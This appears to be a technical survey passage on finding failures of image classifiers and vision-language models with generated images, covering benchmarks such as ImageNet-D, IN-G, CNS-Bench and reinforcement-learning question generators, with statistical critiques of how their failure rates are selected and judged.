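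When an image generator produces rare cases too often, the effect on the failure rate depends on how the tested model handles them. A model that failed on every blue crayfish and no others would have a failure rate of 9% on Imagen's pictures of crayfish and 0.01% in nature. The ResNet-50 in the DeepMind experiments failed on 0.93% of all Imagen's crayfish, so even if every failure involved a blue one, it failed on only about a tenth of the blue ones. The extra pictures of rare cases can be useful to a tester, as long as nobody treats the overall failure rate as a forecast of real-world failures.

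Things that a generator rarely draws correctly are a bigger problem. *Failure Atlas* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from the group behind HiBug2, maps them for two versions of Stable Diffusion. The study combined 758 objects with 437 attributes, such as colours, materials and weather, and generated 25 pictures for each combination tested. Qwen2-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, then picked the best description of each object and attribute from a list. A combination counted as an error if fewer than 80% of Qwen2-VL's answers matched the prompt.

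| Prompt | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Object alone | 162 of 758 (21%) | 91 of 758 (12%) |
| Object and one attribute | 113,418 of 134,816 (84%) | 108,111 of 150,170 (72%) |
| Object and two attributes | 133,850 of 303,893 (44%) | 331,740 of 889,487 (37%) |
| All | 247,430 of 439,467 (56%) | 439,942 of 1,040,415 (42%) |

SDXL Turbo is the better generator but has more errors in total, because a weaker generator gets fewer tests. When a generator fails on a combination, the program stops adding attributes to it. This also explains why the error rate falls from one attribute to two. The program tries two attributes only after the simpler prompts have succeeded, so the 44% error rate for two attributes leaves out combinations that had already failed.

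The counts are probably too high. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen's verdicts agreed with people's 96% of the time on objects, but only about 85% of the time on attributes. A generator that drew every attribute perfectly would therefore score around 85%, only slightly above the 80% threshold. If Qwen's mistakes were random, about one in six perfect combinations would fall below the threshold by chance. That is far below 84%, so most of the errors are likely to be real.

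A combination just below the threshold has the wrong content in more than a fifth of the answers, compared with 1.45% for Imagen on plain prompts. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Imagen's counts only wrong objects. Images of common subjects match their prompts more often, and about 89% of PromptAttack's car images did. The errors that Chen and colleagues show include less common combinations, such as a dusty chopstick and a sitting zebra.

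Newer generators fail on less obvious requests. Stable Diffusion 3.5 tended to draw a pink tomato as red, although it could draw a purple one. Flux.1 had trouble with bent keys and rarely made a camera square. These examples come from case studies, without the large counts available for the older models, but they suggest that generators tend to draw the usual version of an object, which is a drawback when they are used to test vision models on unusual ones.

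### Features missing from the pictures

*Failure Atlas* can find only the gaps that its list of objects and attributes describes. Bohacek, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for gaps without a list. They took 10,000 captioned pictures from LAION-5B and had four generators draw each caption. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a picture down into a few out of many learned features, then measured 32,000 features in the real and generated pictures. For each feature *k*, they computed

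$$\delta(k) = \sigma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x'}[\xi_k(x')] - \mathbb{E}_{x}[\xi_k(x)]\Big)$$

where ξₖ is the strength of the feature, *x′* is a generated picture, *x* is a real one, and σ squeezes the difference into the range from 0 to 1. A feature that is equally strong in both sets has a value of 0.5. Bohacek and colleagues call it suppressed below 0.1 and exaggerated above 0.9.

Suppressed features included bird feeders, DVDs and the blank white areas of documents. Exaggerated ones included wood backgrounds, palm trees and solid dark shadows under animals. All four generators tended to suppress features more than exaggerate them, and features that are rare in real pictures tended to have the largest mismatches. The method can detect only features that its own networks represent, and 10,000 pictures contain few examples of the rarest ones, so the actual mismatches may be larger than those it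 measured.

Exaggerated shadows can make the cause of a failure hard to identify. A classifier that handles heavy shadows badly may do badly on generated animals in every setting, and the prompt will not mention shadows. Repeating the test with another generator may not help, because Bohacek and colleagues found this exaggeration in all four generators and no clear case that was unique to one.

A second generator is more useful for filling gaps. The δ values for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1 had a correlation of 0.82, so the newer version has many of the same gaps as the older one. Version 1.5 had a correlation of only 0.41 with PixArt and 0.46 with Kandinsky. Kandinsky, for example, left out a pan that the other three included. A tester who adds a second generator should therefore choose one from a different family.

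### What a tester can claim to have covered

Generators often leave out a requested condition, as Stable Diffusion did with "lightning" in PromptAttack, so a list of prompts is a poor record of test coverage. It is more accurate to count the images in which a person or a reliable filter has confirmed both the object and the condition. If only 79 of 100 images generated for a condition show it, the tester has 79 valid tests of that condition. The other 21 may also have been intended as the difficult cases. For example, the generator may have drawn a car in plain view when the prompt asked for one almost hidden by snow.

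If a model makes no mistakes on *n* independent confirmed pictures, its failure rate on pictures of that kind is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Three hundred confirmed pictures without a failure therefore put the rate below about 1%, but only for pictures that this generator makes from this prompt. Wiles and colleagues note that a meaningful guarantee beyond that requires the generator to match the true distribution of images. The share of blue crayfish in Imagen's pictures shows that it doesn't match that distribution.

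## Benchmarks built from generated failures: IN-G and ImageNet-D

A search for failures normally ends with a description of a weakness and a failure rate for one model. Researchers can also save the misclassified pictures with their labels so that others can test their own models on them. Wiles and colleagues made two such test sets, IN-G-RN and IN-G-ViT, and Zhang and colleagues presented a third, ImageNet-D, in 2024. Many models do very badly on these sets, partly because the models have real weaknesses and partly because the researchers chose only pictures that at least one model had already misclassified.

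### Pictures generated from captions of hard photographs

Most pictures generated from a plain prompt are easy to classify, so Wiles and colleagues looked for a quicker way to collect failures. Their captioner wrote a caption of at most two sentences for each of the 7,500 photographs in ImageNet-A, and Imagen generated up to a thousand pictures from each caption. The program kept pictures that the tested model misclassified, up to a limit for each caption. Testing a ResNet-50 produced the 12,332 pictures of IN-G-RN, and testing ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, produced the 9,536 pictures of IN-G-ViT. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the ResNet-50 was right 76% of the time and ViT-B/16 was right 80% of the time.

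ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 models had misclassified, so the captions describe scenes where such models failed. But a caption may not mention what caused the failure, and Imagen's pictures may be hard for other reasons. Starting from these captions saves computation, but it limits both sets to the 200 classes in ImageNet-A.

Wiles and colleagues report no human check of the finished sets. Imagen's error rate on plain prompts was 1.45%, or 3.95% if pictures of closely related classes count as mistakes. Porcupines were the only class it consistently got wrong. The share of invalid pictures is likely to be higher in sets that contain only failures. For example, if the tested model failed on 10% of valid pictures, between 13% and 29% of the pictures in such a set would be invalid.

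### Transfer to other models

A failure transfers if another model also gets the picture wrong. Wiles and colleagues trained a second ResNet-50 and a second ViT-B/16 the same way as the originals, but with different random starting values. By the top-3 rule, the second ResNet-50 failed on 78% of IN-G-RN and the second ViT-B/16 failed on 77% of IN-G-ViT, so more than a fifth of the failures in each set were specific to one training run.

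Three models pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k failed on 39% to 53% of IN-G-RN and 50% to 61% of IN-G-ViT. Across a wider group, models that were larger or had more training data generally failed less often.

These rates include invalid pictures, which are especially likely to transfer. The best of the three models had the expected label among its top three predictions for 61% of IN-G-RN, so most of that set is probably valid. But many of the failures that all the models share could come from invalid pictures.

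Wiles and colleagues also measured whether pairs of models fail on the same pictures more often than their accuracies would predict. The usual formula for this is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where *c*_obs is the share of pictures on which both models are right or both are wrong, and *c*_exp is the share expected by chance. They merged the two sets and found a κ of 56% for the two ViT-B/16s and 31% for the two ResNet-50s. For the original ResNet-50 and the original ViT-B/16, κ was −15%, as if each model were strong where the other was weak.

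The negative value follows from how they chose the pictures. Every picture in the merged set had fooled at least one of the two original models, so those models are never both right. If their accuracies on the set are *a* and *b*, then *c*_obs is 1 − *a* − *b*, which is smaller than *c*_exp by 2*ab*. For the second copies, which were not used to choose the pictures, κ was +28%. The same two architectures therefore appear to have opposite weaknesses or shared ones, depending on whether the copies being compared were used to choose the pictures.

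### How similar the pictures are to ImageNet

To check whether the generated pictures resemble ordinary ones, Wiles and colleagues used two measures, FID and KID. For both, a network trained on ImageNet converts every picture into a list of numbers. FID compares the average list μ and the spread Σ of the two sets:

$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \text{Tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big)$$

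KID compares the similarity of pictures within each set with their similarity across the sets, using a similarity function *k*:

$$\text{KID} = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

Here *x* and *x′* come from one set and *y* and *y′* from the other. Both measures are close to zero for two samples of the same kind of picture. These are the distances from ImageNet's test photographs:

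| Set | FID | KID |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 56.6 | 0.0460 |
| IN-G-ViT | 53.9 | 0.0330 |
| IN-G-RN | 48.3 | 0.0305 |
| ImageNet training photographs | 2.3 | 0.0003 |

The generated failures are closer to ImageNet than ImageNet-A's real photographs are, by both FID and KID. FID tends to be higher for smaller sets, and ImageNet-A is the smallest of the three collections of failures, which could account for some of the FID gap. But KID doesn't have this bias and gives the same order.

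The IN-G sets are still far from ImageNet. Some of the distance probably comes from covering only 200 of its 1,000 classes, and some may come from selecting failures, since the network behind both measures learned its features from ImageNet labels. Neither measure can detect wrong labels, so scrambling every label in a set of photographs would leave its FID unchanged.

### Retraining on generated failures

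Wiles and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn to classify these pictures. They trained ViT-B/16 again the same way, except that 5% of each training batch came from four fifths of IN-G-ViT, and tested it on the remaining fifth. They presented this as a defence against people who might use such a search to get pictures past an automatic filter.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on ImageNet | Accuracy on held-out IN-G-ViT |
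|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 82.57% | 5.60% |
| ImageNet and IN-G-ViT | 82.11% | 88.11% |

The 5.60% is an average over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 2.80 points. Exactly these figures would result if one of the five were the original model, which is wrong on all of these pictures by construction, and the other four each scored 7%. Whether or not the original was included, new copies of the model did almost as badly as the original until they were trained on generated failures.

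The final 88% shows that most of the labels are at least consistent, because a model can't learn to predict random mistakes. But consistent labels can still be wrong. If Imagen always drew the same wrong animal for "porcupine", the retrained model would learn to call that animal a porcupine, and the test would count this as correct.

The held-out pictures came from the same generator as the new training pictures, and probably often from the same captions. The model could therefore have learned the look of Imagen's pictures, or that pictures with this look belong to only 200 of the 1,000 classes. To find out whether it had become more robust, Wiles and colleagues would have needed to test it on ImageNet-A, on pictures from another generator or on photographs of the scenes in the captions. They could also have searched the retrained model for new failures, but they report neither this search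 nor any of those tests.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that much of such a gain may not carry over to photographs. They trained a ResNet-18 for ten more epochs with 111,098 additional pictures, either ImageNet photographs or generated pictures that were too easy for ImageNet-D:

| Additional pictures | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.68% | 21.51% | 8.60% |
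| ImageNet photographs | 59.78% | 24.78% | 10.40% |
| Easy generated pictures | 56.56% | 26.12% | 27.86% |

Training on easy generated pictures raised accuracy on hard ones by 19 points, although the model had seen none of the failures. The same training raised accuracy on ObjectNet's photographs by 4.6 points, but ordinary photographs accounted for 3.3 of those points, so the generated pictures added only 1.3.

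### How Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D

To build ImageNet-D, Zhang and colleagues took the 113 classes that ImageNet shares with ObjectNet and combined each one with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. This gave 547 conditions per class and 61,811 combinations in all. Typical prompts described a backpack in a wheat field, a knitted backpack and a leather backpack. Stable Diffusion 2.1 generated the images.

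Most of these Stable Diffusion pictures were easy to recognise. CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of CLIP, correctly classified 95.79% of the pictures with new backgrounds (such as a backpack in a wheat field), 94.02% of those with new textures and 93.75% of those with new materials. It correctly classified only 74.64% of ImageNet's photographs and 66.91% of ObjectNet's.

To make the test hard, Zhang and colleagues kept only pictures that several "surrogate models" all misclassified, then tested other models on those pictures. They tried using one to eight surrogates. Adding surrogates lowered the accuracy of three other models on the remaining pictures, but the decline slowed after four. The four they chose were three versions of CLIP (ViT-L/14, a higher-resolution ViT-L/14 and a ResNet-50) and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet.

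People then removed the invalid pictures. Graduate students did a first round, then 679 workers on Mechanical Turk completed 1,540 tasks of up to 20 pictures each. For each picture, a worker answered whether they could recognise the intended object and whether the object shown could be used as the intended object. Every task also contained a picture that clearly showed the class, one that clearly didn't, and two repeated pictures to test consistency. Zhang and colleagues discarded the answers of anyone who failed these checks. They report 91.09% agreement on a sample of the pictures.

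The question about use is fairly easy to satisfy. People can sit on a low table, so a picture of one might pass as a "bench", and the answer "table" would then count as an error on ImageNet-D. Even so, ImageNet-D is much better protected against invalid pictures than the IN-G sets.

The finished benchmark has 4,835 pictures, of which 3,764 have unusual backgrounds, 498 unusual textures and 573 unusual materials. CLIP labels a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket, and a bench by a swimming pool as swimming trunks. Backgrounds make up 78% of the pictures, so the overall score depends mostly on them.

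### The scores of 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested 25 models. These are some of their top-1 results, in percent:

| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-9 | Stylized-ImageNet | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 62.8 | 27.2 | 74.8 | 16.3 | 10.3 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 32.3 | 81.9 | 22.7 | 12.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 72.1 | 34.8 | 82.5 | 31.0 | 12.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 68.7 | 32.7 | 78.9 | 29.4 | 9.3 |
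| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 64.1 | 43.7 | 79.6 | 44.2 | 21.6 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 54.9 | 85.2 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| LLaVa | 79.3 | 76.0 | 90.8 | 61.9 | 49.7 |
| LLaVa-1.5 | 89.1 | 78.7 | 93.9 | 64.1 | 72.0 |
| LLaVa-NeXT (34B) | 85.8 | 77.5 | 90.5 | 58.0 | 64.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 69.9 | 72.0 |

The last four are vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and a question as input and reply in text. Their task was easier, so their scores aren't comparable with those of the other six.

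All six classifiers scored lowest on ImageNet-D, and ViT-B/16 was 60 points less accurate on it than on ImageNet. CLIP ViT-L/14 classified about 95% of the pictures correctly before the selection and none of those that remained, so these scores don't show that new backgrounds, textures and materials make classifiers fail about nine times in ten. Nobody measured how often the other classifiers failed on the full pool, so the table doesn't give their ordinary failure rates either.

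### Why choosing failures lowers the scores

Suppose a generator makes 10,000 pictures, of which 9,500 are easy and 500 are hard. Every model fails on 2% of the easy pictures and 60% of the hard ones, and within each group the models' mistakes are independent. All the models are therefore about 95% accurate. Now keep only the pictures that every surrogate model gets wrong, and test a new model of exactly the same quality:

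| Surrogate models | Pictures kept | Accuracy of the new model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 95% |
| 1 | 490 | 62% |
| 2 | 184 | 41% |
| 4 | 65 | 40% |

The new model's score has dropped by 55 points, even though the model is no worse than before. Adding more surrogates would barely lower the score further, because almost all the remaining pictures are already hard. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar levelling off after four surrogates, although real pictures don't divide neatly into two groups.

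In the example, if the models had no difficulties in common, the new model would still be 95% accurate on the pictures that remained. ResNet-101's score of 12.6% is therefore good evidence that different models share hard cases, but it doesn't show how common those cases are. CLIP ViT-L/14 failed on only 4.2% of the pictures with new backgrounds, so the ones included in ImageNet-D are at most 4.2% of that pool. A model could fail on all of them and still be about 96% accurate on the pool.

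Zhang and colleagues point out that models do worse on ImageNet-D than on ObjectNet, even though ImageNet-D changes only one thing about each object and ObjectNet changes several. ImageNet-D consists of images selected because models failed on them, which is enough to explain the difference. ObjectNet, ImageNet-9 and Stylized-ImageNet were not filtered to remove images that models recognised. ImageNet-A is a closer comparison because it also consists of selected failures.

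Zhang and colleagues ran the most useful control themselves. They applied their selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs:

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Selected ImageNet photographs | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVa | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

The selected photographs were even harder than ImageNet-D, even though no unusual backgrounds or materials had been added to them. Zhang and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence that generated failures transfer about as well as natural ones. It also means that the low scores on ImageNet-D can't show that unusual settings are especially difficult. The selected photographs probably include many with wrong labels, because every surrogate is likely to fail on a mislabeled photograph, and this could explain why they were harder than the screened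 pictures in ImageNet-D.

Selection also complicates comparisons between models. Three of the four surrogates were versions of CLIP, so the benchmark favors pictures that are hard for CLIP. The other CLIP models in the table still scored higher than the ImageNet classifiers, and their lead might have been larger without the selection. Zhang and colleagues also tested four methods of making a ResNet-50 more robust by altering its training pictures. One of these, DeepAugment, reduced the error measure for ImageNet-C from 81.74 to 70.31 but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-D from 10.22% to 9.37%. They conclude that ImageNet-C is a poor guide to this kind of robustness. That may be true, but all the ResNet-50s they compared are very similar to a surrogate, and they all score about 10% on ImageNet-D, which makes differences between them hard to detect.

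### Two possible answers

VLMs answer in free text, which is hard to score against a fixed list of classes. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked each VLM to choose the main object in the picture from two options, the correct class and the wrong class with the highest probability under CLIP ViT-L/14. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so LLaVa's 49.65% on ImageNet-D is no better than chance, even though it is more than twice CLIP's score in the table.

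LLaVa did worse than chance on textures (40.53%) and materials (36.28%), meaning it chose CLIP's wrong answer more often than the correct one. This is unsurprising because LLaVa processes images with CLIP ViT-L/14. LLaVa-1.5 uses the higher-resolution version, which was also a surrogate. Their errors are therefore weak evidence that the failures transfer to unrelated models.

Guessing also makes the fall in accuracy look smaller. If a model knows the answer for a share *k* of the pictures and guesses the rest, its accuracy is

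$$p = k + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-k), \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = 2p - 1$$

MiniGPT-4's accuracy fell from 88.77% on ImageNet to 71.96% on ImageNet-D, a drop of about 17 points. By this formula, the share it answered without guessing fell from 78% to 44%, a drop of 34 points. The correct class also comes first in the printed prompt, so unless Zhang and colleagues varied the order, a model that tends to choose the first option would score too high.

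### Later models and fresh pictures

All of these models date from early 2024 or before, so their scores don't show how current models perform. Sahota (2025), in *AIMv2 Outperforms CLIP on Synthetic Dataset ImageNet-D*, a tutorial on the website of the software company Voxel51, reports that Apple's image model AIMv2 did better than CLIP. How much this result means depends on which version of CLIP was used, because three versions score zero on ImageNet-D by construction and even a mediocre model would beat them.

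It is fairer to select a difficult condition on one set of pictures and measure it on another. Li (2026), in *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images*, did this with real photographs by cutting out objects and pasting them onto new backgrounds. With eight kinds of object and eight kinds of background, there were 40,320 possible pairings that gave each kind of object its own background. Li used 20 of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the hardest of these pairings and tested the other 20 on it.

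On the photographs used to choose it, the hardest pairing lowered the other classifiers' accuracy by 7.4 points compared with random pairings. Picking the worst of so many candidates tends to exaggerate the drop, and after correcting for this, Li could be confident only that it was at least 1.3 points. On new photographs, accuracy still fell by 6.6 points, from 50.3% to 43.7%, with a lower bound of 4.2 points. A few labels accounted for most of the drop, which was largest for airplanes on buildings and trucks on the sea.

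The drop of 6.6 points is much smaller than the 40 to 60 points that classifiers lost on ImageNet-D, but it is easier to interpret because it measures the effect of a condition we can name on pictures that nobody selected for being misclassified. Zhang and colleagues could get a similar measurement by generating a hundred new pictures of plungers on badminton courts and counting the errors. If the models misclassified most of the new pictures, the error would be systematic, but if they misclassified only a few, the original picture was probably just an awkward one.

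Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, avoided selecting failures altogether. Their benchmark has 192,168 generated pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, with 14 changes of style or weather at several strengths. For each class and change, they trained an adapter, a small set of adjustments θ_LoRA to the generator's weights θ. At strength *s*, the generator uses

$$\theta^{*} = \theta + s\cdot\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

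A higher *s* gives more snow or a stronger cartoon style. The adapter is inactive for the first quarter of the denoising steps, so the layout of the picture stays roughly the same. Dünkel and colleagues can find each picture's failure point, the lowest strength at which a classifier gets it wrong.

They also compared ways of removing invalid pictures. A filter that used only CLIP's score for how well a picture matched the text removed 90% of the invalid pictures but also 36% of the valid ones. It removed many hard pictures, which made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. Their own filter, which combines CLIP with a second network that compares each picture with the unaltered version, removed 88% of the invalid pictures and only 12% of the valid ones. In a user study, about 1% of the pictures in the finished benchmark were invalid.

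The classifiers' ranking sometimes changed as the effect got stronger. For example, a standard vision transformer was the best of the models compared on mild painting styles but did worse than others on strong ones. A harder test doesn't always change the ranking, though. In Li's experiment, the hardest pairing reversed none of the 79 reliable differences in accuracy between pairs of classifiers.

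Dünkel and colleagues also checked their generated weather against OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs labeled with conditions such as snow and fog. They trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs. Its accuracy was about 95% on mild generated weather and fell at higher strengths, but remained higher than on the real photographs. They attribute the gap to differences in image quality and size among the photographs. Generated pictures may also be easier to classify, as they were for CLIP before Zhang and colleagues selected the failures.

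After fine-tuning on CNS-Bench pictures, a ResNet-50 gained more than 10% on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions. Eight of the 14 changes in CNS-Bench imitate styles from ImageNet-R, so the model had already trained on similar styles. But the ImageNet-R pictures were not made by the generator, so the gain is better evidence of improved robustness than the 88% on held-out IN-G-ViT pictures.

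## Searching for failures in vision-language models

A classifier only names what is in a photograph of a street, but a vision-language model (VLM) can also answer questions about it, such as how many people are at the crossing, what the sign says, or whether the bus is in front of the van. To search for failures in a VLM, researchers therefore have to choose a question as well as an image, and establish the right answer, which is no longer a class label. Zhang and colleagues avoided both problems in ImageNet-D by giving VLMs two class names to choose from, but this test can't reveal that a model misreads signs.

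Several recent searches use other VLMs to write the questions and judge the answers. A reported failure may therefore be the judge's mistake.

### A questioner trained on the tested model's mistakes

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, built a search from three models. (A different Jain and colleagues fitted boundaries in CLIP's space in 2022.) A questioner writes questions about a photograph, the tested model answers them, and a verifier decides whether each question is valid and each answer correct. The verifier is a larger VLM that reasons in text before giving its verdict. Only the questioner changes during training. In the main experiment, the questioner and the tested model were both Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model with three billion parameters, and the verifier was Qwen3-VL-30B-Thinking. The photographs were 1,000 everyday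 scenes from the COCO collection.

A valid question has to be grammatical, ask one self-contained thing, require the photograph, and have an unambiguous answer. The reward for a question *Q* is

$$R_Q = \lambda_{\text{scale}}\,(\delta_{\text{emb}}+\delta_{\text{ifreq}})\,V_Q\,(1-C_Q) - \lambda_{\text{penalty}}\,(1-V_Q)$$

*V*_Q is 1 if the verifier accepts the question and 0 if it doesn't. *C*_Q is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer. So the questioner earns a positive reward only for a valid question that the tested model gets wrong. The two λs set the size of the reward and the penalty.

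The δ terms give new kinds of question a higher value. δ_emb is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the new question and the most similar question that the tested model has already got wrong on the same photograph. δ_ifreq is 1/(1 + *n*), where *n* is the number of stored questions, across all photographs, that begin with the same two words as the new question.

Suppose a photograph shows four cups on a table, and the questioner generates "How many cups are on the table?" The tested model answers "three". The verifier counts four, so it accepts the question and rejects the answer. If nine stored questions begin with "How many", δ_ifreq is 0.1. If the most similar earlier failure on this photograph has a similarity of 0.6, δ_emb is 0.4. With both λs set to 1, the reward is 0.5. It would have been 0 if the tested model had answered "four", and −1 if the verifier had found the question invalid.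 The program then stores the question, so a nearly identical question about this photograph will receive a smaller reward.

The training method, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same photograph. The program converts the reward *R*_g of each attempt into an advantage:

$$A_g = \frac{R_g - \bar R}{s}$$

Here *R̄* is the average reward of the group's attempts and *s* is the standard deviation. If four attempts earn 0.5, 0, 0 and −1, their advantages are 1.15, 0.23, 0.23 and −1.61. The program adjusts the questioner to make attempts with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely, while limiting how quickly it changes. Even the two questions that the tested model answered correctly become slightly more likely, because the last attempt's reward brings the average below 0.

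The questions grew longer and less direct during training. Instead of naming the object they were about, as early questions did, later ones described it, for instance as a surface sprinkled with granular elements, so the tested model had to identify the object before answering. The questions tested spatial reasoning throughout, but their main focus shifted from estimating quantities to unusual details and identities.

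*FuzzingRL* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to find VLM failures. It is inspired by fuzz testing, in which software engineers feed a program many varied inputs to make it fail.

### Strength and diversity of the failures

Jain and colleagues measured strength by the share of valid questions that the tested model got wrong, with Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model not used in training, judging the questions and answers. They measured diversity in three ways. The Vendi score estimates how many clearly different questions a set contains, lexical diversity measures how varied the first two words of each question are across the set, and the skill count is the number of different abilities the questions require, as grouped by a language model.

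They compared the trained questioner with four others:

- the same model without training
- a version fine-tuned on questions from existing tests of VLM weaknesses
- ConMe, a prompting method that bases its second round of questions on the tested model's first answers
- expert iteration, which fine-tunes the questioner five times on its own successful questions

| Questioner | Valid questions | Failures among valid questions | Vendi score | Lexical diversity | Skills |
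|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 83.7% | 32.2% | 56.3 | 0.30 | 109 |
| Fine-tuned on existing tests | 83.9% | 37.0% | 43.8 | 0.23 | 99 |
| Expert iteration | 88.4% | 38.4% | 53.4 | 0.19 | 103 |
| ConMe | 76.6% | 39.9% | 61.8 | 0.30 | 107 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.4% | 47.6% | 65.0 | 0.53 | 126 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 86.7% | 50.7% | 85.4 | 0.57 | 109 |

Reinforcement learning raised the failure rate by about 15 percentage points over the untrained questioner. Even without training, the questioner caused a failure with almost a third of its valid questions, so it isn't hard to find failures in this small model.

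A high failure rate doesn't make a search better. When Jain and colleagues removed both δ terms from the reward, the failure rate rose to 66.7%, but lexical diversity fell to 0.16 and the skill count to 108, because the questioner had settled on a few templates that reliably caused errors. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on how the researchers set the reward, and it doesn't estimate how often the tested model would fail on ordinary users' questions.

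Jain and colleagues summarise the rise from 109 to 126 skills as 16% more failures, but these numbers count all the skills that valid questions called for, including questions that the tested model answered correctly. Eleven skills appeared only with reinforcement learning, among them detecting damage (a 51.0% failure rate) and judging how connectors join (54.6%). These eleven skills had an average failure rate of 50.4%, only about three points above the questioner's overall rate, so they were about as hard for the tested model as the rest.

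Larger tested models failed less often, but the improvement varied by skill. With a three-billion-parameter questioner, the failure rate for spotting fine differences fell from 58.2% in the smallest tested model to 12.2% in the largest. Sign recognition improved much less, from 57.5% to 49.9%, and logo recognition from 56.6% to 49.3%. Qwen3-VL-8B got 29.4% of the valid questions wrong with this questioner and 39.0% with a seven-billion-parameter one.

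Jain and colleagues conclude that a larger model alone won't fix the persistent weaknesses. But the judge's mistakes could also produce apparent weaknesses that persist as the tested models grow. Many signs and logos in everyday photographs are small or blurred, and a judge that misreads one will mark every model's correct answer wrong. None of the tested models had more than about eight billion parameters, so the results also don't show whether much larger ones have the same weaknesses.

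One question that Jain and colleagues present as a success shows how hard it is to judge validity. It asks "what traffic light" is immediately left of a train and south-west of a stop sign. A model needs several steps to find the light, and even then it's unclear what would count as a correct answer. The verifier's rules also exclude compositional questions, so if this one passed, the verifier applied them loosely.

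### When the verifier is wrong

With four cups on the table, two models that each count either three or four can produce four outcomes:

| Tested model's answer | Verifier's count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three | Four | Real failure, rewarded |
| Three | Three | Real failure, missed |
| Four | Three | False failure, rewarded |
| Four | Four | Correct answer, no reward |

The reward for a valid question depends on whether the two models disagree, so the questioner can learn to write the kinds of question that the verifier itself gets wrong. It also gets no reward for questions that expose a weakness both models share. Shared weaknesses are a particular concern in this experiment because the verifier and all the tested models belong to the Qwen family, and related models may well have similar weaknesses.

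Using Gemini for the final measurements is a sensible safeguard. Jain and colleagues also compared Gemini's verdicts with those of five Mechanical Turk workers per example. The workers and Gemini agreed on validity in 80% of 2,000 samples and on failure in 75% of 1,200. Both figures describe the reliability of Gemini, not of the Qwen verifier that supplied the reward.

Jain and colleagues call this strong agreement, which seems generous. Gemini judged about 83% of the questions valid. Two judges who each answered "valid" at random 83% of the time would agree on 72% of the samples, so the observed 80% is only modestly better than chance. For failures, chance agreement is about 50%, so the observed 75% is more informative, but people and Gemini still disagreed on a quarter of the verdicts. Some of those disagreements may be the workers' mistakes.

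The trained questioner leads ConMe by less than eight points. Gemini's mistakes would shrink the measured lead if they were equally common for every method. They could exaggerate it if Gemini made more mistakes on long, indirect questions, which the trained questioner writes more often. Jain and colleagues report that their human study confirmed the gains reflected real failures.

Judging mistakes, like invalid images, do more damage when the tested model is good. Let *r* be its true failure rate, *a* the share of correct answers that the judge rejects, and *d* the share of wrong answers that it catches. Then

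$$\text{share of false failures} = \frac{a\,(1-r)}{a\,(1-r)+d\,r}$$

If a search wrongly flags 10% of correct answers as failures (*a*) and catches 90% of real failures (*d*), about 11% of the failures it reports are false when the tested model fails on 48% of questions. That share rises to half when the model fails on 10% of questions, and to 84% when it fails on 2%. A VLM search that generates its own images also has to handle invalid images.

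### A teacher that writes, answers and grades

Hashmi, Zolfaghari and colleagues (2026) rely even more heavily on one judge in *VisionPsy-Nano*. To improve a 460-million-parameter VLM, small enough for a phone, they used Qwen3.6-27B as a teacher to find its weaknesses. The teacher receives an image, a reference question and answer from the dataset, and a catalogue of known weaknesses, then writes up to four new questions with expected answers. The small model answers them, and the teacher grades the answers with the image in view. At the end of the round, the teacher rewrites the catalogue using recent failures.

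The program chooses more images from the sources on which the small model is currently failing. It picks a source *s* with probability

$$p_s \propto \frac{\epsilon}{|S|} + (1-\epsilon)\,\hat r_s$$

where |*S*| is the number of sources and *r̂*ₛ is the failure rate so far on source *s*. The constant ε is 0.35, which ensures that the search keeps returning to sources where the model has been doing well.

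In 300 rounds, the teacher graded 17,811 answers and found 78.3% wrong or only partly right. Like the failure rates of Jain and colleagues, this figure comes from a search designed to concentrate on weak spots. The catalogue started with 13 weaknesses that the researchers suspected, and the teacher added 24. Some were more specific versions of known problems, such as misreading stem-and-leaf plots or matching the wrong row and column in a table. Others can't occur in a classifier, because it doesn't write text. The small model refused to answer, produced gibberish when asked for simple arithmetic, wrote invalid JSON (a structured text format that programs read), and described things that weren't in the image.

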